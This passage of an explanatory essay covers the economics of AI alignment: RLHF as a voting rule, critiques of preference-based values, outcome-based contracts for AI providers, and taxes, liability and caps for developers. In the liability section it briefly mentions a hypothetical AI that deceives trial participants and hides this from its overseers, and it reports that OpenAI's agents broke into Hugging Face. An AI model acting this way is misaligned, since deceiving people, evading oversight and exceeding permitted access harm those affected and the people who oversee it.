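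The assumption about weighted sums is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can include squares or combinations of other features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether adding squares predicted people's choices better, and found a clear improvement only for kidneys, where accuracy rose from 87.8 to 89.1 percent. Even there, ignoring the squares would have reduced total welfare by only about 1 percent, and by at most 4 percent in the other three data sets. The results still depend on choosing features that capture what people care about, and on knowing which decisions the model will face.

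The method has two other limits as a way to weigh everyone's interests. First, it infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so a decisive person may count for more than a hesitant person with the same views. Second, the kidney study measures the welfare of the people who judged the cases. Designers can use it to satisfy those judges on average, but the patients' own interests count only as far as the judges care about them.

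### Rules that resist manipulation

If people know that strong preferences count for more, they have an incentive to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a family of rules called voting by issues removes this incentive. Each decision the model faces is a separate issue, and people indicate only which option they prefer. Because an extra vote never makes an option less likely to win, and a vote on one issue doesn't affect any other, people always do best by voting honestly.

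This family includes majority voting on every decision and random dictatorship, which picks a participant at random and does what that person wants. A single model can replace the lottery by choosing each option about as often as participants favour it. RLHF comes close to random dictatorship if people almost always choose the option they prefer, each person has the same influence on every decision, and training covers the decisions the model will face. If people's choices also reflect how strongly they feel, anyone can gain by exaggerating.

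This seems to conflict with the finding that RLHF rewards lying because it uses the Borda count, but the two results assume that the developer uses the reward model in different ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a system that seeks the highest-scoring answer, so a small change in the votes can replace one winner with another. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two options with probabilities that reflect people's votes.

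Random dictatorship can lose almost all the possible welfare in the worst case. In the four data sets, it lost between about a sixth and two fifths, compared with the utilitarian optimum:

| Decision | Average size of the larger side | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 70% | 41.8% |

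The loss was smaller where people agreed more. But these figures measure the loss from a lottery, and other rules in the same family may lose less. If 83 percent of people prefer an option and everyone cares equally, majority voting always picks it and loses nothing. Random dictatorship picks it 83 percent of the time and loses about a third of the gain over tossing a coin. When a minority cares much more, random dictatorship can do better than majority voting. In the example with X and Y, it gives 116 points on average, compared with 60 for majority voting and 200 for the utilitarian choice.

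Designers can also set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, and maximise total welfare within that limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is the same as giving extra weight to the people the floor protects. In the city's case, a floor of 3 rules out policy A. Weighting group 3 more than 1.5 times as heavily as the others in the utilitarian sum would give the same result. If designers raise the floor as high as possible, the rule becomes a version of maximin.

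In the chatbot data on 2,387 people, the utilitarian model, RLHF and random dictatorship all left some people worse off than a random choice would have. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

### Who chooses the welfare function?

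The economist John Harsanyi proved that a social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it treats risk consistently and is indifferent whenever every individual is indifferent. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, and leave open who that should be. They add that developers who use RLHF already set weights implicitly when they decide whose choices to collect. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator unless a democratic process can correct the mistake.

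*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two ways to decide which values should constrain an AI system. Experts can derive the values from ethical theories, or the people affected can choose them. Either group could supply the comparisons for RLHF or write a constitution, a list of principles that an AI system uses to judge answers during training.

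In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved the AI company Anthropic, members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public's model performed at least as well as the other, but the process still let the majority's principles govern everyone. The project shows that developers can train a working model on principles chosen by the public, though participants did not choose between welfare functions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds no sign that developers have meaningfully adopted such processes. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public keep revising the principles over time.

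Any such process needs a rule for combining votes, which raises the same problem again. If each of the city's three groups voted for the welfare function that served it best, groups 1 and 2 would choose the utilitarian sum and outvote group 3, and the city would adopt policy A. Rawls proposed that people choose principles as if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone who might belong to any of the three groups would have to take the 1 in the table as seriously as the 9s.

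## Do preferences capture what people value?

Welfare functions, voting rules and RLHF combine people's interests in different ways, but all three usually rely on data about what people choose. Economists call a preference inferred from a choice a revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on observable choices rather than private feelings.

Suppose Mia has $10, and bread and apples cost $1 each. She buys six loaves and four apples when she could have had four loaves and six apples, so she reveals that she prefers the first basket. If the price of bread then rises to $1.50 and the price of apples falls to 50 cents, the first basket costs $11 and the second $9. If she still has $10, she can buy the second basket without contradicting herself, because she can no longer afford the first. If she had $11 and bought the second basket, no fixed ranking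 would explain both purchases.

If a person's choices are consistent enough, economists can also attach numbers to them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms acts as if they were maximising the average value of a utility function. If a car has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, then a bicycle has a utility of 0.7 for someone who thinks it exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of a car.

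Alignment researchers had practical reasons to borrow the theory. Choices are plentiful and easy to record, and utility is a single number, which is what reinforcement learning requires. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers look for a reward function that would explain what a person does. Like RLHF, this method assumes that people usually pick the better option and err at random.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this outlook preferentist. Preferentists hold that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or the combined preferences if it serves many. Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these claims.

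### How choices can mislead

Random errors average out over many choices, but psychologists have found that many errors are systematic. A patient may refuse an operation when told that 10 percent of patients die, but accept the same operation when told that 90 percent survive. A system that learned from only one of these answers would assign a high probability to its conclusion about what the patient wants, and more answers to the same wording would only raise that probability. Choices also don't show which of them are mistakes. The same losing chess moves could come from someone who wants to win but plays badly or someone who wants to lose and plays well.

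Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. On this assumption, a decision someone considered for a week is better evidence of what they value than one they made in a second.

Other people can also manipulate a choice. Someone opens an app to message a friend and scrolls through videos for an hour. Their usage record looks the same as that of someone who wanted to watch videos for an hour, so a recommender trained on it offers more of them. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about someone who puts career before relationships, whose choice could reflect ambition or pressure from others.

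People also adapt their wants to poor options, as the economist Amartya Sen argued about those who have long been deprived. A woman whose village never had a secondary school may have stopped wanting to study. An assistant that learned from her choices would have no reason to mention a scholarship. Even people who have not adapted can only choose from what is on offer. In a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 325*), Edelman observes that picking a toothpaste or one of two presidential candidates reveals little about how someone wants to live.

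Sen also showed how a norm can make a person's choices inconsistent with a single ranking. A dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would take an apple if there were two. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing seems to reverse, though the guest's taste for apples has not changed. The guest is following a rule against taking the last one, which a ranking of "apple" and "nothing" leaves out.

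### Reasons behind a ranking

People sometimes cannot rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must choose between a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and a materially secure one without political freedom. She may not prefer either. If she thought them exactly equal, an extra $100 in one country should make her prefer that one, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function assigns each country a number, so it has to represent her as either preferring one or finding them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences had gaps of this kind.

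A ranking also omits the reasons for it, which matter when circumstances change. Suppose Ann and Bob both take the train rather than fly, Ann because of carbon emissions and Bob because he is afraid of flying. If an airline introduced a zero-emission plane, Ann might switch and Bob would not. Their past choices are identical, so a system that learned only from those choices would make the same prediction for both.

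Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as cost, comfort and emissions, then weighs those standards against one another where she can, and finally decides. The weights may depend on the situation, and some options may stay unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one aim for another.

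For broader systems, they would replace preferences with standards that suit the system's social role and that the people affected have agreed on. A pupil may prefer a tutor who supplies the answers, but that tutor is doing the job badly. This proposal explains why satisfying a user can be the wrong aim, but people would still have to agree on what makes a good tutor or assistant.

### How common is the assumption?

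Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 to measure how far alignment research depends on preferences. By their count, 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 percent used utility maximisation, whether or not they said so. Only 9 percent based values on principles, and 91 percent did not say which group of people's values the system should follow.

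The sample is biased towards these results. Smart and colleagues began with four heavily cited papers, found 576 papers that cite them, sorted these by citations and kept those that dealt seriously with value alignment. All four starting papers belong to the line of research that produced RLHF, and one has "human preferences" in its title. Researchers who cite them are more likely to use preference data than those who work on, say, formal rules for machine ethics. The percentages apply to influential work up to 2024 that builds on RLHF, and Smart and colleagues do not claim that their sample is complete.

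Two of the researchers read each paper and answered the same list of questions. Their answers often matched, but they would have matched fairly often by chance. Suppose two readers each answer "no" 80 percent of the time at random. They will both say "no" in 64 percent of cases and both say "yes" in 4 percent, so they will agree in 68 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two readers with the same rate of "no" answers agreed on 75 percent of papers, kappa would be (75 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for all the readers at once.

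| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define value? | 75.1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 84.2% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Is its description of values thin or thick? | 52.8% | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Another measure, which assumes that chance agreement is always 50 percent, gives 0.50 for the question about definitions and about 0.7 for preferences and utility. The three headline findings are therefore moderately reliable, but the finding that only 3 percent of papers had a "thick" description of values is not. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of about 85 percent, although agreement on the 15 questions in their table averages 70 percent.

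The 87 percent figure largely follows from how they define utility maximisation. They describe it as an inherent part of RLHF, so a sample built around RLHF was bound to contain a lot of it. Training a model to raise a score also does not require believing that people have one fixed utility function. A developer can ask people which answer better follows a written principle and train on their judgements in the same way.

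The 79 percent figure is more informative, because a researcher can use RLHF and still define values. Leaving the word undefined does little harm in a paper about faster training, but it matters more when a company sells a system as aligned with human values. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament relied on such a claim, which nobody had independently evaluated, when it chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives.

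### The economists' reply

Economists can answer that critics mistake utility for self-interest. A utility function can represent any complete and consistent ranking, whatever the reasons for it. Suppose Mia's utility is her own income plus half of her friend's. She would rather have $6 while her friend has $10 (a utility of 11) than have $10 while her friend has nothing (a utility of 10). The choices of Sen's dinner guest also become consistent if "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" count as different outcomes.

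Behavioural welfare economics studies how to judge welfare when people make mistakes or are manipulated. In B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's approach, economists set aside choices made in conditions that distort judgement. They then count one option as better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. Suppose most employees stay in a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically, but few join when they have to fill in a form. If both kinds of choice count, the approach doesn't rank being in the plan against being out of it. If an economist decides that the form distorted people's judgement and sets those choices aside, the approach ranks being in the plan as better.

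Edelman and colleagues object that this decision requires a view of what is good for people, which people's choices do not supply. They are right, but their own approach also depends on judgement, because they have to decide which of people's stated reasons to believe.

The flexibility of utility functions is also a weakness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a function could assign 1 to exactly what a shopper bought and 0 to everything else, which would explain every purchase without predicting any. An economist who adds politeness to the apple example predicts better only because they already know about politeness. The reply shows that utility functions can express norms and altruism, but an AI system would still have to learn about them from something other than choices alone.

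### Thick models of value

Written instructions are one source of such information, and AI companies already use them in constitutions. Edelman and colleagues find them too open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. Adding instructions after each failure can unexpectedly change how a system interprets the earlier ones.

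Thick models of value are a proposed way to describe what people care about together with their reasons, norms and context. Such a model restricts what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without dictating which values people hold. It might exclude aims that are only a means to something else, such as getting rich, or require that a norm be one a community actually practises. It could also record when one value improves on another. For example, someone who is always blunt may learn that honesty sometimes needs tact, and the model would classify this as growth rather than a random change of taste.

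In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a way to collect values in this form. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response and records the answers on a "values card". Klingefjord and colleagues report that some people began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" but went on to describe chances for the girl to consult mentors with more life experience.

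Participants then look at pairs of cards and judge whether someone who moved from one value to the other would become wiser in that situation. The researchers combine these judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to those that people consider wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group that Edelman co-founded, first tried the method with 500 Americans. In a representative sample, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

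That acceptance is notable for such a divisive subject, but people can find a process fair even if it records their values incorrectly. A chatbot that keeps asking for deeper reasons may uncover what lies behind a participant's appeal to scripture, but it may also lead the participant away from scripture. For some believers, obedience to scripture is itself the value, not a slogan that hides one. Researchers could test for steering by having differently designed chatbots interview the same people, and by asking participants months later whether they still endorse their cards. Edelman and colleagues list how to distinguish moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

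Norms may be easier to collect because people display them in public. In the podcast interview, Edelman describes a method of Zhi-Xuan's that first infers what each person is trying to do, then looks for situations where people regularly set their goals aside, as drivers do at a red light. Edelman also suggests testing any thick model by checking that it can express familiar values and norms but not things that are neither.

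### A contract that pays for benefit

Edelman and colleagues want to use such models to change what companies are paid for. An AI provider earns the same subscription fee whether its product helps people or just takes up their time. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (2025) proposes an intermediary that buys on behalf of many users and pays providers according to the benefit they deliver. AI would make it affordable to interview users about what they want and whether they got it. The intermediary would group users with similar aims and invite providers to bid, with a minimum and a maximum price. A confident provider could accept a lower minimum in return for a higher maximum.

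Some industries already pay for results. Airlines pay for maintenance based on how many hours their planes can fly, and some insurers pay hospitals based on patients' health. These contracts work where both sides can measure the result cheaply. *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026), which applies contract theory to consultants' fees, similarly treats the visibility of outcomes as one of two informational factors that shape how firms charge.

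In the podcast interview, Edelman imagines 10,000 people who use a chatbot for learning or personal growth. Suppose each would normally pay $20 a month, and 40 percent get the benefit they wanted. The intermediary offers the provider $10 per user plus $20 for each user who benefits. The provider could raise the share who benefit to 70 percent by spending $2 per user on a better product. Assessment costs another $1 per user.

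| Per user, per month | Subscription, same product | Contract, same product | Contract, better product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who benefit | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Payment to provider | $20 | $18 | $24 |
| Cost of improvement | $0 | $0 | $2 |
| Provider keeps | $20 | $18 | $22 |
| Total cost to user | $20 | $19 | $25 |

With an ordinary subscription, the improvement would cost the provider $2 and earn nothing unless it attracted new customers. Under the contract, making the improvement leaves the provider $4 better off than doing nothing and $2 better off than under the subscription, so the provider has reason to sign. Each user pays $5 more, and the share who benefit rises by 30 percentage points, so users as a group gain if the benefit is worth more than about $17 a month to each person who gets it.

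The provider might instead inflate the reported benefits. Suppose it could spend 50 cents per user on flattery and reminders, so that 70 percent of users reported a benefit when only 40 percent had one. It would then keep $23.50 per user, more than it would earn by improving the product. If an auditor who discovered this cut the payment to the minimum of $10, the provider would keep $9.50, and cheating would pay less than honest improvement once the chance of discovery exceeded about 11 percent. As in the solver-auditor game, the auditor needs an incentive to keep checking.

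Users may misreport too. A user who falsely denies any benefit reduces the total payment by $20. If that money went back to the user, many would lie. If the intermediary shared it among all 10,000 users, the liar would gain a fifth of a cent. Sharing removes the motive to lie, but it doesn't make people answer carefully. Even honest answers can be wrong. A reader commenting on the Meaning Alignment Institute's proposal cited a 2025 study in which software developers thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down.

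The $1 for assessment would pay for 400 interviews a month at $25 each. With a random sample of that size, the measured share would usually fall within 4.5 percentage points of the true one, an error worth up to 90 cents per user. The interviews still would not show whether the chatbot caused the benefit. People might feel better because it is summer, or learn more because they are studying for an exam. The intermediary would need a comparison group to find out, which can be expensive. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* describes a study of social media feeds whose organisers budgeted $20 to recruit each participant through advertising, but found in 2024 that it cost $50 to $90. At those prices, recruiting 400 people would cost $20,000 to $36,000. AI can reduce the cost of interviewing people more than the cost of finding them.

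Any measure of benefit can also become paternalistic. For example, an assessor might class someone's wish for a chatbot's company late at night as dependence. The intermediary works like a hired coach if users set their own goals, but it needs some authority to overrule them. Even a user's own goals can conflict, as when a person who asked in January for less screen time wants more in March, so the contract has to specify which request counts.

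As safeguards, the institute proposes that intermediaries would be audited non-profits with open methods, and that users could choose among several. This competition relies on people choosing the intermediary that is best for them, but the case for intermediaries begins with doubts that people choose what is best for them. An intermediary that told users what they liked to hear might attract more of them than one that measured their progress honestly.

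Providers would also have to take part. The same commenter expects people to stay with the assistant they are used to, so a provider that disliked a new measure could threaten to leave and take its users with it. *Consumer Agents* (2026) describes how companies have long used lawsuits and technical barriers against tools that act for consumers, as Amazon is now doing successfully against people who shop with AI agents. An intermediary with 10,000 users may be large enough to interest a sales department but too small to overcome such resistance. One with millions of users would have more bargaining power, but Edelman names concentrated power as the danger the institute thinks about most.

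### The planned trial

The institute has designed a 200-person trial in which an AI system would interview participants about what their lives lacked, suggest activities, and decide how to spend $20,000, or $100 per person, according to its funding page, *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*. The researchers would compare the results with participants' ordinary spending. The institute obtained funding and announced the trial for the summer of 2025. That August, in *Looking for testers for a Social App*, it was recruiting testers for an app that suggests activities for friends, and planned to add contracts later. In a further funding proposal, *LLM Market Intermediaries*, it requested $190,000 and scheduled the 200-person test for the autumn. In mid-2026 the institute was still promising early results on the original funding page but had not posted any there.

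Even a successful trial would leave the chatbot contract largely untested. The payments would go to venues and social event organisers, not to an AI company that could influence thousands of users' answers. The institute also acknowledges that a group of 200 would not include the people who try to exploit a larger system. In a closer test, a chatbot provider would get a contract like the one in the table, and users would be randomly assigned to the contract version or the ordinary one. Some months later, interviewers not paid by the provider would find out which group was better off.

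## Can taxes, liability and caps make developers count the harm to others?

A contract that pays a chatbot provider for helping its users gives the provider no reason to avoid harming anyone else. Governments have three main ways to make developers consider such harm. A Pigouvian tax charges the developer for each unit of a harmful activity, at a rate equal to the harm that unit causes. Strict liability makes the developer compensate the people it injures, even if it was careful. A quantity cap limits how much of the activity the developer may do.

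### What a regulator or court has to know

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*, explain that the right tax equals the marginal net damage, which is the harm from one more unit of the activity, but that this figure is usually hard to establish. A regulator generally needs the same estimates of harm and cost to set either a tax or a cap correctly. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) disputed the assumption, which economists often make, that a tax needs less information because a firm knows its own costs and can decide how far to cut back. The exception is an activity that does the same harm per unit at any scale. The regulator can then charge that amount and let the firm decide how far to cut back.

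Liability moves much of the forecasting to the developer, which has to predict what harm it may have to pay for. A court measures the harm after it happens, but also has to decide who caused it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) thinks this suits AI better than it suits climate change. A ton of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount to climate risk, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter, so a tax works better than lawsuits. With AI, nobody knows how much risk a particular decision by a developer adds, but people can often trace an injury to the system that caused it.

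In the United States, someone injured by an AI system usually has to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil notes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that not releasing the system does not count as such a precaution. Under strict liability, the injured person would not have to prove negligence. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

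Strict liability also rewards safety research. Suppose a new technique would cost a developer 3 and prevent 5 of expected harm, but nobody else in the industry uses it. Under a negligence rule, a developer that followed standard practice would owe nothing, so it would have no reason to spend the 3. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so adopting the technique would save it 2.

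### When a cap beats a tax

If a regulator knew everything, a tax and a cap would lead to the same result. Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator is unsure what it costs a firm to cut back.

Suppose a data centre takes water from a town's river. The regulator estimates that the tenth unit of water each day is worth 10 to the company and that each further unit is worth 1 less. The true values are equally likely to be all 2 higher or all 2 lower. The tenth unit also harms the town by 10, so the regulator considers a tax of 10 per unit or a cap of 10 units. Under the tax, the company takes 12 units if water is worth more than expected and 8 if it is worth less. Under the cap, it takes 10 either way.

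| Harm to the town | Ideal amount of water | Average loss with the tax | Average loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit does 10 of harm | 8 or 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Each further unit does 3 more harm than the one before | 9.5 or 10.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When the harm per unit is constant, the tax is better by 2, because it lets the company use more water when water is worth more. When the harm rises steeply, the cap is better by 4, because the tax lets the company drain the river too far. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap gives the same answers:

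σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the company's costs, 2² = 4. C″ is how fast the cost of saving another unit of water rises, which is 1. B″ is how fast the benefit of saving another unit changes, which is 0 in the first case and −3 in the second. A cap works better if the benefit of saving another unit changes faster than the cost.

The formula omits uncertainty about the harm itself because that uncertainty makes both tools equally inaccurate, so not knowing how dangerous AI is does not favour a cap. A cap is favoured when there is a threshold, such as Weitzman's examples of the pollution level that makes a river unfit for swimming and the number of planes needed for an emergency rescue. By the same reasoning, a tax might suit the steady harm from generating electricity for a chatbot, while a strict limit would suit access to a system that could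 help someone make a biological weapon.

The result changes if harm tends to be high when cutting back is expensive. For example, a new ability might make an AI system both more profitable and more dangerous. Developers facing a fixed tax would then cut back least when the harm was greatest, which strengthens the case for a cap.

Taxes do better than caps when many firms have different costs, because a single rate leads the firms that can cut back cheaply to do most of the cutting. But Hsu points out in *Prices versus quantities* that a cap with tradable permits can do the same. There are also few leading AI developers, and they use similar methods, so the advantage is probably small.

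### Compute budgets and energy caps

O'Neill and colleagues suggest limiting how much energy data centres use, or setting "compute budgets" that ration computation. They favour caps because a cap still limits use when greater efficiency encourages people to use more. High taxes would let a system that uses a lot of energy continue if its benefits were large enough to cover the tax.

Caps on energy and computation are fairly easy to enforce. Weitzman notes that regulators can hardly measure the pollution seeping out of an open-pit mine, but can easily check which equipment the mine has installed. Electricity meters and computer chips are similarly easy to check. Energy use is also a reasonable measure of some environmental harm.

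Computation is a much less precise measure of danger. In O'Neill and colleagues' own data, the smallest model scoring above 60 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, halved in size about every three months between 2022 and 2024. The estimate rests on only five models, but at that rate the required size would fall to about a twelfth within a year. A limit meant to prevent a dangerous ability would soon fail unless the regulator kept lowering it, and a lower limit would also block more harmless systems.

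### Making haste unprofitable

In the race between two developers, a firm gains 1 from haste whatever its rival does, so any charge above 1 on haste makes care the better choice. The regulator doesn't need to know the exact harm, because in this example the harm from haste always outweighs the gain. If some fast releases had large benefits, such as a medical system that saved lives, too high a charge would delay those as well.

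For a fine to deter a firm, the firm must also expect to pay it. If the firm gains 1 by rushing and the regulator detects only one hasty release in five, the fine has to exceed 5. If the firm can pay at most 4, the expected fine is 0.8 and the firm still gains 0.2 by rushing. The regulator would then have to detect more than one hasty release in four to deter it.

A cap has the same problem. A rule that every developer must test its systems for six months in effect caps hasty releases at zero. Developers will obey it only if they would lose more than they gain by breaking it, or if an inspector can stop the release.

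### Harm too large to compensate

Limits on what a firm can pay matter most for catastrophes. A developer with $100 billion pays no more for causing $1 trillion of harm than for causing $100 billion, and after a large enough disaster there may be no courts left. Weil therefore wants developers to pay for catastrophic risk in near-miss cases, where a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more.

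In Weil's example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

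American law makes such awards difficult. Courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and are reluctant to set them at many times the compensation, and here they would be 200 times as large. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change these rules. The size of the award also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the court put that chance at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows how the system failed, while a regulator has to decide beforehand.

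A more serious difficulty is that near misses may be rare. The $2 billion matches the risk only if every such release leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million, so the damages would have to rise to $20 billion. Few companies could pay that. Weil accepts that the method works badly if developers think near misses are unlikely. Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In a reply to readers of the summary, Weil suggests basing punitive damages on how much precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

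Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. Developers would then pay a premium as soon as they released a system, and an insurer could refuse to cover a release that an overconfident developer wanted to make. In the race, insurance could make it possible to collect a fine of 6. If one hasty release in five were detected, the expected fine would be 1.2, and an insurer that could recognise haste would add at least that much to the premium. But many insurers now exclude AI from their policies. If none would offer cover, only companies rich enough to insure themselves could release systems.

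The United States handles liability for nuclear accidents differently. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits operators' liability, requires them to insure up to that limit, and leaves the public to bear any further losses. The researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested it as a possible model for AI, relying mainly on regulation to prevent harm. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not how to make a highly capable AI system safe, so developers need an incentive to learn how.

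### Untraceable harm and developers abroad

Courts cannot hold a developer liable for harm that nobody can trace to it. If Meta released a model for anyone to download and terrorists used it to build a biological weapon, Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable. But if the release helped Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI rushed its next system in response, and that system hurt someone, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil therefore suggests that governments may need to regulate such releases directly.

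The harm from Mark's polarising recommender is just as hard to trace. A tax would not require a victim to sue, but the government would need something to measure. A tax on the hours people spend on the network would treat time spent in hateful arguments the same as time spent talking with friends.

A court can order a foreign developer to pay but may have no way to collect. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce one another's judgments, but doubts it is feasible. A government can tax or restrict what foreign companies sell in its own market, but not what they do elsewhere. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) modelled several governments regulating pollution that crosses borders, and found that each would choose between a tax and a cap by comparing its own costs and benefits. A government that chooses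 this way leaves out the harm to foreigners.

### The law in late 2026

Legislators have proposed much more liability for AI developers than they have enacted. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while centre-right members said the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). After OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

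Senate negotiators in the United States have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A draft proposal by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they are preparing bills that could come in January.

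A New Jersey bill comes closer to strict liability. It would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill was still in committee in mid-November. Providers would owe this duty to users, so the bill might not help someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot.

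### When a fine becomes a price

A charge can also backfire if it replaces a norm that was already restraining people. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to wait when parents arrived late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They removed the fine twelve weeks later, and the researchers kept counting late pick-ups for another four weeks.

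| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and cannot choose between them. Parents may have felt guilty about taking advantage of a teacher's kindness until the fine made extra care seem like a service they could buy. Or they may have feared an unstated punishment, such as losing their child's place, until the fine showed that nothing worse would happen. The fine was also small compared with the price of a babysitter, which was 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

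Later studies suggest that a penalty's design matters. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examines fines for collecting children late from centres in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, where late arrivals fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. All the town's centres introduced the fines at the same time, so other changes that year may have contributed to the fall.

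In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) asked people about similar situations in an online survey. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine and went back to their earlier answers when it ended. The researchers found very little sign that fines weakened social motives, though what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. In the *Fee vs Fine* experiment, some participants took more money when they faced a penalty and others stopped taking any, so an average can hide opposite reactions.

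None of these studies tested companies, which may respond to fines differently from parents. But professional norms probably restrain some AI developers. Suppose a developer in the race stays careful because its staff would object to a hasty release, and losing their goodwill would cost it 1.2. If a fine of 0.5 persuaded the staff that haste was an ordinary business expense, the developer would gain 0.5 by rushing, even after paying the fine. A fine above 1 would deter it even without the norm. The French example also suggests that regulators should explain the harm behind a penalty and keep a harsher one in reserve, such as a ban on releasing new systems.

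### Judgements that no market supplies

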